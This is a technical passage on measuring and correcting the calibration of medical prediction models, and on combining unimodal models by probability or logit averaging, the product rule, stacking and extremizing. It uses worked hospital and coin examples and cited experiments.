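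The proposed method fits a correction to part of the test data and measures how much it helps on the rest. Its versions overestimated the true calibration error in only 13% to 34% of the draws, but the default version's estimate was typically only 84% of the true error. For two-class models, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-frequency bins was about as accurate as the default version, so it remains a reasonable choice for test sets of this size.

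No method of estimating calibration error works in every case. Most models give nearly every patient a different prediction, so there is usually only one outcome per prediction, and any method must assume that patients with similar predictions have similar risks. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows how large the error can be for the squared version of ECE. If a model's predictions cover an interval around 50%, then for any method there is a population in which the method's average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125, however large the sample. In such populations, risk jumps erratically between neighbouring predictions, which is unusual in practice.

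Chatterjee and Barber propose a calibration measure that doesn't use bins. They sort the patients by prediction, multiply each patient's error (the outcome minus the prediction) by the next patient's, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average to zero. If it underestimates a run of patients, neighbouring errors tend to both be positive, and their products raise the average. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared ECE.

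### The Brier score and log loss

A model that can't tell patients apart can also have an ECE of zero. If it predicts 43%, the base rate among the thirty patients, for every patient, all the predictions fall in one bin, where the observed share is also 43%. On new patients, the ECE would stay close to zero as long as the base rate held.

The *Brier score* is the mean of (p − y)², where y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Lower scores are better. In the group that the original model gives 0.80, the eight ill patients contribute 0.04 each and the two healthy ones 0.64 each, an average of 0.16. The other two groups average 0.24 and 0.09, so the overall Brier score is 0.163.

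When every patient in a group has the same prediction, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between predicted and observed risk, so a lower value is better. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's observed risk and the base rate, and it measures how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it is the same for every model tested on the same patients. For the halved predictions, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0675 − 0.0822 + 0.2456, or 0.231. The original model has the same resolution and a reliability of zero, while the constant forecast has a resolution of zero.

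| | Original model | Halved predictions | Constant 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.217 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.231 | 0.246 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.653 | 0.684 |

ECE gives the original model and the constant forecast about the same score, and ranks both far ahead of the halved predictions. The Brier score ranks the constant forecast last. This order makes sense because doubling the halved predictions repairs them, but no correction can give the constant forecast any resolution.

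*Log loss* is the average over patients of −log(p) for those who are ill and −log(1 − p) for those who are healthy, where p is the predicted probability of illness. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. For an ill patient, a prediction of 1% has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6, and a prediction of 0% has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss. Both are *proper* scores, meaning a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability. The Brier score depends heavily on the base rate, though. If 1% of patients are ill, predicting 1% for everyone gives a score of 0.0099, so developers can only compare the scores of models tested on the same patients.

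*Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (Tran, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the two measures disagreeing. Its classifiers predicted 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, for 211,130 chest X-ray studies. One used features from RAD-DINO, a network trained on images alone. Another used features from BioViL-T, which was trained on images paired with radiology reports, and a third used both sets of features joined together. The fused model averaged the three classifiers' logits after putting them on a common scale.

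Those averages are not probabilities, so Tran and colleagues converted them with Platt scaling, which multiplies a logit by one fitted number and adds another. They fitted both numbers for each label on 21,113 validation studies and tested the result on 42,226 others.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO alone | 0.827 | 0.0125 | 0.0858 |
| BioViL-T alone | 0.805 | 0.0125 | 0.0887 |
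| Joined features | 0.837 | 0.0139 | 0.0836 |
| Fused | 0.840 | 0.0140 | 0.0832 |

The two single-source models have slightly lower ECE than the fused model, which has the best Brier score. An average calibration gap of 0.014 corresponds to a reliability term of about 0.0002 if the gaps are similar in size, so the differences in Brier score come almost entirely from resolution. Predicting each label's base rate for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.121, estimated from the base rates in the whole collection.

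Tran and colleagues ran no significance test on these figures, and the fused model's lead over the joined features is only 0.0004. All three classifiers also used the same X-rays as input, so the study provides little evidence about combining different modalities.

### Calibration slope and intercept

ECE gives the size of the error but not its direction. The *calibration slope* and *calibration intercept* do, and developers find them by fitting a logistic regression to the test patients:

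logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(p)

The slope, b, is 1 for a calibrated model. An overconfident model that predicts a 95% risk of illness for a group in which 80% are ill, and a 5% risk for a group in which 20% are ill, has a slope of 1.39/2.94, or 0.47. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough.

Developers usually estimate the intercept, a, with b fixed at 1. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk overall. If an image model is trained where half the patients had pneumonia, then used in a clinic where 10% do, its intercept is log(1/9), or −2.20, provided only the base rate has changed. Developers apply the same base-rate correction before combining models.

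Few studies of multimodal models report ECE, Brier score, or calibration slope and intercept. In *BCMM*, Yang and Hu (2026) used MRI scans and clinical data to predict whether breast cancer would remain after drug treatment in 201 patients, and they presented calibration only as a reliability diagram. At a threshold of 50%, their model predicted remaining cancer in 98 patients, but 145 had it. Yang and Hu had rebalanced the classes during training, so the model's probabilities were probably too low, by an amount that a calibration intercept would have measured.

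### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration fits a correction using data from patients the model did not see in training. The correction can adjust either each unimodal model's output or the fused probability, and the two approaches give different results.

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by one number, T, which developers choose to minimise log loss on the calibration patients. A T above 1 moves all predictions towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. This can fix overconfidence and underconfidence centred on 50%, but it cannot fix a wrong base rate because it never moves a prediction from one side of 50% to the other.

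*Platt scaling* replaces the logit z with a + b × z and fits a and b. It can correct a wrong base rate as well as predictions that are too extreme. Temperature scaling of a two-class model is the special case with a = 0 and b = 1/T. Logistic-regression stacking is the same method with a logit from each modality, so it combines the modalities and recalibrates in one step.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration patients by score and starts with each patient's outcome, 0 or 1, as the estimated risk. Wherever a risk is higher than the next one, it merges the patients involved and gives them all their average outcome, repeating this until no risk is higher than the next. For example, six patients in order of rising score might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third merge to 1/2, which is still higher than the fourth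 patient's 0, so the three merge to 1/3. The final risks are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. These risks form a step function of the score, and a new patient gets the risk of the step that their score falls on.

The halved predictions show what each method can repair. The table gives the results of fitting each one to all thirty patients.

| Group | Halved prediction | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Observed |
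|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Temperature scaling fails because every prediction is below 50% and it cannot move any of them above 50%. The best temperature, T = 1.95, improves the predictions for groups A and B but worsens those for C. Platt scaling comes close, but it applies a linear function to the logits, and halving a probability does not change its logit linearly. Isotonic regression is exact, but this overstates how well it works, because it reproduces the observed frequencies of the patients it was fitted to.

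Flexible calibration methods can perform poorly on new patients when the calibration set is small. If 20 of 200 calibration patients are ill, a fitted intercept has a standard error of at least 0.24, and an error of that size would move a prediction of 10% by about two percentage points. An isotonic step based on 20 patients with a risk of 40% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) warns that isotonic regression avoids wrong assumptions about the shape of the error but is more likely to overfit the calibration data.

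A common rule of thumb is to have about 1,000 calibration cases before using isotonic regression. For a rare disease even that may be too few, because only about 20 of 1,000 patients have it at a base rate of 2%.

Experiments mostly favour simple, smooth corrections. Guo and colleagues calibrated a 110-layer network on 5,000 photos from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. A version of Platt scaling with a full matrix of weights, more than 10,000 parameters, raised the ECE to 25.5%.

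*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Smooth corrections beat those that sort predictions into bins. The study ranked methods by improvement in proper scores instead of ECE, because a correction can lower ECE while damaging the model's ability to tell classes apart.

### How isotonic regression creates ties

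In the example with six patients, three end up with a risk of 1/3 even if their original scores were 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. A doctor who has time to see only one of them can no longer tell which had the highest original score. The AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct. If the original scores would order 70% of such pairs correctly among new patients, the ties reduce that to 50%.

The loss doesn't appear on the calibration patients, whose AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.89 in the example because isotonic regression only merges patients whose outcomes were out of order. Developers therefore have to check for the loss on separate test patients. Platt scaling creates no such ties, but *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that it preserves each class's AUROC only if developers apply it to each class without rescaling the results to add up to 1. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change how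 patients rank for a given disease, although it never changes a patient's predicted class.

The ends of the isotonic curve cause another problem for late fusion. In the example, the method assigns a risk of 0 based on one patient and a risk of 1 based on two. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so logit-based rules fail. Under the product rule, a single 0 makes the whole product 0, as happened with the postal digits. Developers who use these rules need to limit isotonic probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

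### Are current networks well calibrated?

Neural networks are usually described as overconfident because of work by Guo and colleagues. They found that miscalibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They proposed that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident.

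Newer networks can instead be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three recent image networks tested on ImageNet, a large collection of web photos. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate network. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

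They then retrained several networks on four sets of medical images, which ranged from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans. Both old and new convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image. The skin images were the only set on which post-hoc calibration helped as much as it had on web photos. Isotonic regression had beaten temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical images. Developers therefore can't infer a medical model's calibration from how well calibrated the same type of network is on web photos.

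Correcting calibration does not make models equally well calibrated. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, tested large pretrained networks on images of retinas, tissue samples and chests. The networks with higher expected calibration error (ECE) before temperature scaling generally still had higher ECE afterwards.

Corrections can also fail when the images change. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean ImageNet photos and applied it to photos with blur, noise and other damage. At the two highest levels of damage, the correction raised the ECE of one recent network, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. This is probably because EVA was underconfident on clean photos, so the correction made it more confident. Damage lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the extra confidence made its calibration worse on damaged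 photos.

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) found that results on one medical dataset do not predict which correction will work on another. It ranked calibration methods by ECE for networks trained on paired images and text, on a source dataset and again on datasets from elsewhere. Across 30 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged −0.06, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated.

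Developers who move a model to a new hospital should refit its calibration correction on that hospital's patients. If only the base rate has changed, refitting the intercept is enough, and this takes far fewer patients than fitting a new isotonic curve.

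## Do calibrated models stay calibrated when they are combined?

Calibrated models usually don't stay calibrated when they are combined. Averaging their probabilities makes the result underconfident, and the product rule makes it overconfident if the modalities share information. Developers can correct either error, but they need data from patients who have every modality.

### The pooling theorem

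Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The proof uses only variances and covariances. Let Y be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let q = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ be the pool of two forecasts, p₁ and p₂.

If a forecast p is calibrated, the share of ill patients among those who receive a prediction of p is p. The average of p therefore equals the base rate, and the average of Y × p equals the average of p². Subtracting the squared base rate from both of the last two averages gives Cov(Y, p) = Var(p). This holds for p₁ and for p₂, so:

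Cov(Y, q) = w·Var(p₁) + (1 − w)·Var(p₂)

Var(q) = w²·Var(p₁) + (1 − w)²·Var(p₂) + 2w(1 − w)·Cov(p₁, p₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

Cov(Y, q) − Var(q) = w(1 − w)·Var(p₁ − p₂)

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive unless p₁ and p₂ always agree, because they have the same average and any disagreement makes their difference vary.

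The sign shows that the pool is underconfident. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against q has a slope of Cov(Y, q)/Var(q), which is above 1, so the observed risk rises faster than the predicted risk. This slope is interpreted in the same way as the calibration slope, although it uses probabilities instead of logits.

This matters more when the models disagree more. Suppose two models are weighted equally and their pooled predictions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 5 points, the calibration slope is 1.02, which is too close to 1 to notice. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is 1.25. Models that see different modalities probably disagree more than copies of one network do, so the problem is likely worse in late fusion than in ordinary ensembles.

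### Two tests in 1,000 patients

In the earlier hospital example, 100 of the 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia, and patch and high fever are independent given the diagnosis. Each model assigns a 40% probability of pneumonia to patients with its finding and 4.7% to the rest, and both models are perfectly calibrated.

| Findings | Patients | Image model | Note model | Average | Observed share ill |
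|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and fever | 45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Patch only | 105 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Fever only | 105 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 745 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The averaged probability is about right for patients with one finding, far too low for those with both, and too high for those with neither. The calibration slope is 1.70.

The average is still a better forecast than either model. Its Brier score is 0.068, compared with 0.074 for each model alone, and the improvement of 0.0065 is exactly w(1 − w)·Var(p₁ − p₂), the quantity in the theorem. Disagreement between the models improves the average's predictions but also pulls them towards the base rate, which makes them underconfident. The average's own probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.081, worse than the 0.068 it achieves. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement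 and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the result to other proper scores, with underconfidence always equal to twice the expected disagreement.

The theorem applies to the population as a whole, but the average can still be too high for some patients with positive findings. In the earlier case where patch and phrase coincide in as few ill patients as possible, only 18% of the patients with both are ill, but their averaged probability is 40%. The 80 patients with exactly one finding are all ill, but their averaged probability is 22%.

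Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a similar argument for problems with many classes, using a model's confidence in its predicted class. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence in its chosen class can't exceed the members' average confidence in their own choices. If the members are calibrated, that average equals their average accuracy. So if the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, which is the usual reason for building one, its accuracy must be higher than its confidence.

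### Multiplying evidence that overlaps

The product rule gives the correct probability for every group in the table, because patch and fever are independent given the diagnosis. It is wrong if the phrase in the note merely describes the patch. The rule then assigns a probability of 80% to 150 patients, of whom 60 are ill, and 2% to the other 850, of whom 40 are ill. It predicts 138 cases of pneumonia among the 1,000 patients, when only 100 are ill.

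Most pairs of modalities fall between independence and duplication. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example. A coin's chance of landing heads is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two observers each see a different flip and estimate the chance that the next flip is heads. An observer who saw heads should say 2/3, and one who saw tails should say 1/3.

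| Flips seen | How often | Average | Product rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| One of each | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two tails | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Averaging the models' probabilities gives an underconfident result, while the product rule gives an overconfident one. Two flips of the same coin are separate events, but both reflect the coin's bias, so the second adds less information than the first. Severity probably plays the same role in pneumonia as bias does in the coin. A severe infection tends to cause both a denser patch in the lung and a higher fever, so the two findings are correlated among ill patients even when neither model sees the other's input.

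In the bell-curve model from the earlier section on stacking, the calibration slope is exactly 1/(1 + r) for the product rule and 2/(1 + r) for an equal average of logits, where r is the correlation between the two models' evidence within each group. At r = 0.5, the slopes are 0.67 and 1.33. The product rule is calibrated only at r = 0 and the equal average only at r = 1, so averaging logits has the same problem that Ranjan and Gneiting found in averaging probabilities.

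### Why averaging overconfident networks can look calibrated

Many practitioners believe that averaging several networks improves calibration. It often does, because the networks are overconfident and averaging pushes the other way.

The coin example shows how the observers' overconfidence can cancel the underconfidence that averaging introduces. Suppose each observer says 75% after heads and 25% after tails. The averages are then 75%, 50% and 25%, which are exactly right. Correcting the observers to 67% and 33% before averaging makes the average underconfident. The errors cancel only when they are the same size, though, so observers who said 90% after heads would still produce an overconfident average.

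Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for how averaging models' predictions affects calibration. They subtract the Brier score a model would be expected to get if its probabilities were correct from the score it actually gets. The difference is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. For a linear pool of two models with weights w and 1 − w, the difference is the weighted average of the members' differences minus a disagreement term, which is 2w(1 − w) times the average squared gap between their predictions. The pool's difference is therefore zero when the members' weighted average difference equals the disagreement term.

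The test used CIFAR-100 and networks with the same architecture but different initial random weights. Single networks classified 70.8% of the photos correctly, and the ensemble classified 78.4% correctly. The ECE here is based on confidence in the predicted class, and the Brier score is a sum over all 100 classes.

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of those networks | 5.9% | 0.308 |
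| Single networks after temperature scaling | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members made the ensemble's calibration more than twice as bad. Rahaman and Thiery remark that nearly all the early work on ensembles studied the situation in the first two rows, which explains the belief that averaging produces calibrated predictions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, gives the same explanation for human and statistical forecasts, crediting Hora (2004) with showing that linear pooling can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

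Averaging networks that are already underconfident makes their calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery trained some networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to lower confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a single network had an ECE of 7.3%, an average of four had 12.4% and an average of fifteen had 13.9%. Newer image networks are often underconfident even without mixup, so developers shouldn't rely on averaging to cancel calibration errors.

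Wu and Gales also used CIFAR-100, with ensembles of four network designs. For LeNet, a small old design, the ECE was 3.2% when they corrected the members before averaging and 2.2% when they corrected the average. For the three stronger designs, the two orders differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Correcting the members first therefore does not always raise the ECE as much as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, and the increase probably depends on how much the members disagree. Wu and Gales then combined all four designs, each already calibrated, using fitted weights that ranged from 0.02 for LeNet to 0.49 for the best network. The combination had an ECE of 2.2%, and a further correction reduced it to 1.2%.

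In these experiments, every member received the same photo. The theorem makes no assumption about inputs, so it also applies when members receive different modalities, but the sizes of the errors may be different in that case.

### Averaging logits or probabilities

Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, compared the two averages directly. They use "late fusion" for feature concatenation, but the ensembles they recommend combine separate unimodal networks. They report that averaged logits are well calibrated without any correction. The ECE of ensembles with one network per modality supports this in some settings and contradicts it in others:

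| Data | Each network alone | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs, equal training data | 0.117 and 0.117 | 0.024 | 0.121 |
| ImageNet pairs, 3% and 97% of the data | 0.334 and 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.216 |
| Emotion clips, full audio and video | 0.243 and 0.141 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| Emotion clips, video network trained on 10% | 0.243 and 0.344 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Emotion clips, video network trained on 33% | 0.243 and 0.474 | 0.260 | 0.128 |

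Burenko and Vetrov made two artificial modalities from ImageNet by dividing the photos into two sets and training a network on each. They tested the networks on pairs of different photos from the same class. Two such photos have little in common beyond their class, so the modalities are almost independent given the class, and the right rule is close to adding the logits. Averaging the logits gives half their sum, so the result would be underconfident if the networks were calibrated. The result was nearly calibrated, probably because the networks' overconfidence offset the underconfidence from averaging, which would make this another case of two errors cancelling.

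The emotion clips come from CREMA-D, which contains recordings of actors speaking lines with different emotions. With full training data, averaging logits again gave the lower ECE. When the video network was trained on only 10% or 33% of its data, averaging probabilities gave the lower ECE. This was still true with ten networks instead of two. In the 33% case, the ECE was 0.078 for averaging probabilities and 0.193 for averaging logits.

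A likely reason is that a logit has no upper limit. If one model gives a patient a 99.9% risk and the other gives 30%, averaging the probabilities gives 65%, while averaging the logits gives 95%. One very overconfident model can therefore dominate a logarithmic pool, whereas a linear pool limits each model's influence to its weight. Burenko and Vetrov's results support averaging logits when the networks are similarly overconfident. They are also a reason to check each network's calibration first when one modality is weak or has little training data.

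### Correcting the pooled prediction

The simplest remedy is to pool first and then recalibrate the result. The table below shows several corrections fitted to all 1,000 patients in the hospital where patch and fever are independent.

| Method | Patch and fever | One finding | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| The same, then temperature scaling | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
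| The same, then Platt scaling | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Averaged logits | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The same, then Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Stacking on logits | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Observed | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Temperature scaling moves the most important prediction the wrong way. The prediction for patients with both findings needs to rise from 40% to 80%, but temperature scaling can't move a prediction across 50%, and the best single temperature lowers this one to 38%. The method worked for Rahaman and Thiery because their 100 classes were equally common, so they had underconfidence to correct but no low base rate to account for.

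Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the *beta-transformed linear pool*. It passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged. If both are 2, the curve is 3q² − 2q³, where q is the average, and it turns the coin observers' 67% into 74% and their 33% into 26%, close to the correct 75% and 25%. Equal values of α and β leave 50% unchanged, so a rare disease needs unequal ones. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities. The method remains less common than the plain linear pool, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

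Forecasting researchers also use *extremizing*, or pushing a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues multiply the average logit by one fitted number. They tested the method on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used rules. *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of this literature, puts the fitted number between 1.16 and 3.92 and lists the beta-transformed pool among the rules the method beat on the Brier score.

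Multiplying the logit pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is wrong for a disease with a base rate of 10%. Doubling the logit of 40% gives 31%, the same mistake as the product rule makes without the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the point with rain: if it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the correction should raise the forecast, not lower it. A version that pushes away from the base rate is:

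logit(p) = logit(π) + d × (average logit − logit(π))

For two models, d = 1 is the logarithmic pool and d = 2 is the product rule. The coin example needs d = 1.58, and in the bell-curve model d is 2/(1 + r). So d measures how much new evidence the second modality adds. Extremizing is not always right. In the statistical model of *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), some pooled forecasts should be made less extreme, but if the forecasters hold different amounts of information, more than half should be made more extreme.

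All these corrections are limited because they use only the pooled prediction. Suppose one patient has predictions of 40% and 2%, and another has 21% and 21%. Both average 21%, so any correction applied to the average gives both the same risk. If the modalities are independent given the diagnosis and the base rate is 10%, the correct risks are 11% and 39%. Averaging logits would give these two patients different risks, but when one modality should have more weight than the other, it would still give the same risk to some other pairs of patients whose correct risks differ.

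Stacking avoids this because it weights each modality separately. For two models it fits three numbers, as many as the beta-transformed pool with a fitted weight, while extremizing with a known base rate fits one. With plenty of paired patients, logistic regression on the logits is the better choice. With few, fitting only d is safer. Rahaman and Thiery fitted a single number, the temperature of a CIFAR-10 ensemble, on only 50 images and repeated this with 100 different sets of 50. The ECE fell from 13.9% to an average of 3.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Fifty patients would provide much less information for the fit if only five of them were ill.

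### Calibrate before pooling, after it, or both?

A linear pool needs to be recalibrated after pooling. Correcting only the individual models always leaves the pooled probabilities underconfident where the models disagree, and can make calibration worse than no correction, as it did on CIFAR-100. Correcting the models first is still useful if they are miscalibrated in different ways, for example because their training base rates differ, since otherwise the average combines probabilities that aren't comparable.

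Correcting individual models with temperature or Platt scaling does not change the combined predictions if the models are then stacked by logistic regression on their logits. Dividing a model's logit by 2 doubles the weight that the regression gives it, and the regression's constant absorbs any fixed shift. The first correction can change the combined predictions if it is isotonic, if the stacker takes probabilities as inputs, or if the developers penalise large weights.

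The product rule needs calibrated models, since an overconfident model's odds imply a likelihood ratio that is too extreme, and this error carries over to the combined probability. The combined probability also needs to be corrected unless the modalities are independent given the diagnosis.

Taking the maximum also requires calibration both before and after fusion. It favours overconfident models, and even when the models are perfectly calibrated, it overestimates risk because it always picks the higher number. In the hospital of 1,000 patients, it assigns a 40% risk to all 255 patients with at least one finding, but only 33% of them are ill.

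A hospital can easily do both steps because they use different patients. It can calibrate the image model on held-out patients who have an X-ray and the note model on held-out patients who have a note, and adjust both to the base rate of the clinic where doctors will use them. It then pools the predictions and fits a final correction with few parameters on the smaller group of patients who have both. The first step also gives the hospital a usable probability for a patient with only a note, to whom the final correction does not apply.

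## When is a combination more accurate than its best member?

An average of two models is more accurate than the better one if the models are about equally accurate, or if they disagree enough to make up for the difference in accuracy. Including a much weaker model can make the average less accurate than the stronger model alone. Some diagnoses depend on reading both inputs together, and no rule that combines separate predictions can make them.

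### The condition for two models

For each patient, let the models' errors be e₁ = p₁ − y and e₂ = p₂ − y, where y is the 0/1 outcome. The Brier scores, B₁ and B₂, are the averages of e₁² and e₂². The equal-weight average of the two predictions has the error (e₁ + e₂)/2, and squaring this and averaging over patients gives:

Brier score of the average = (B₁ + B₂ + 2C) / 4

Here C is the average of e₁ × e₂. If model 1 is the better model, the average beats it when this score is below B₁, which means:

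B₂ + 2C < 3B₁

Dividing C by √(B₁B₂) gives the "uncentred" correlation between the two models' errors, which is calculated without subtracting each model's mean error. Suppose the image model has a Brier score of 0.07 and the note model 0.10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, C is 0.067 and the average scores 0.076, which is worse than the image model alone. If the correlation is 0.5, C is 0.042 and the average scores 0.063, which is better. The average and the image model score the same when the correlation is 0.66.

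The weaker the second model is, the lower the correlation has to be:

| Second model's Brier score | Average wins if the error correlation is below |
|---|---|
| Equal to the first's | 1.00 |
| 10% higher | 0.91 |
| 20% higher | 0.82 |
| 50% higher | 0.61 |
| Twice as high | 0.35 |
| Three times as high | 0 |

Low correlations between models' errors are hard to find in medicine, because no model can tell which patients in a risk group will turn out to be ill, and all models share that part of the error. In the earlier hospital of 1,000 patients, patch and fever are independent given the diagnosis, yet the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.82. The average beat both models there because they were equally good. At that correlation, it would still have beaten the better model if the other's Brier score had been up to about 20% higher.

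Equivalently, the average is more accurate than the better model if the mean squared gap between the two predictions is more than 2 × (B₂ − B₁). For scores of 0.07 and 0.10, that threshold is 0.06, or a typical gap of about 24 percentage points. This form is convenient because developers can measure the gap without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

### Unequal weights

If the models differ in quality, it makes sense to give the better one more weight. The weight on model 1 that minimises the Brier score of a linear pool is:

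w = (B₂ − C) / (B₁ + B₂ − 2C)

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for two unbiased forecasts of a quantity. With the best weight, the weaker model improves the pool whenever C is below B₁, which in the example means any correlation below 0.84.

An older, cruder method weights each model by the inverse of its past error and ignores the correlation. It gives the image model a weight of 0.59. *Forecast combinations* credits the method to Bates and Granger (1969).

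| Error correlation | Image model alone | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0700 | 0.0634 | 0.0614 | 0.0608 (w = 0.67) |
| 0.8 | 0.0700 | 0.0760 | 0.0736 | 0.0697 (w = 0.92) |

At a correlation of 0.5, the crude method achieves most of the possible gain. At 0.8, it still performs worse than the image model, and even the best weights improve on that model by only 0.0003. A developer could then reasonably leave out the note model.

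The best weight is unknown in practice, and a weight estimated from few patients can be less accurate than equal weights. An error in the weight raises the Brier score by the square of that error times the mean squared difference between the models' predictions. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, equal weights are off by 0.17. By the usual standard error of a regression slope, a weight estimated from about 25 patients is off by as much on average, so estimating the weight is better than using equal weights when the sample is larger than that. If the note model's Brier score were 0.08 instead of 0.10, the best weight would be 0.57, and it would improve on equal weights by only 0.0003. It would then take about 170 patients for an estimated weight to match equal weights. Rare diseases require more patients, because the models tend to disagree about the patients whose outcomes are hardest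 to predict. Estimating the weight therefore takes fewer patients and improves the score more when the models differ more in accuracy.

Forecasters have repeatedly found that simple averages match or beat elaborate weighting schemes, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights are often further from the optimum than equal weights are. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a learned combination of two time-series models beat a plain average of the same two in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

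The difference in accuracy between fitted and equal weights is also hard to detect. Frazier and colleagues simulated series in which the best weight was 0.25, fitted the models and the weight on half of each series, and tested on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the fitted weight was significantly better than equal weights in a standard test less than half the time. They propose fitting the models and the weights together in one step, which late fusion doesn't allow because it trains the models separately.

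### Separate networks against joined features

The Brier condition compares an average with its members, but developers also need to know how an average compares with feature concatenation, the most common alternative. Burenko and Vetrov compared the two at equal size. They tested one audio network plus one video network against a joined network with an audio encoder and a video encoder, which has about as many parameters as the pair. They also tested the pair against two audio networks and two video networks. They averaged logits and measured accuracy, so the Brier formula does not apply exactly, but the same trade-off between weakness and disagreement does.

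On CREMA-D, the clips of actors expressing emotions, the results over five training runs were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feature concatenation | 56.7% |
| Best of six concatenation methods that balance the modalities | 65.0% |
| Two audio networks | 58.2% |
| Two video networks | 62.8% |
| One audio and one video network | 71.1% |

The mixed pair was the most accurate, although its accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs. Adding modules that exchange information between the encoders at earlier layers raised the accuracy of concatenation only to about 59%.

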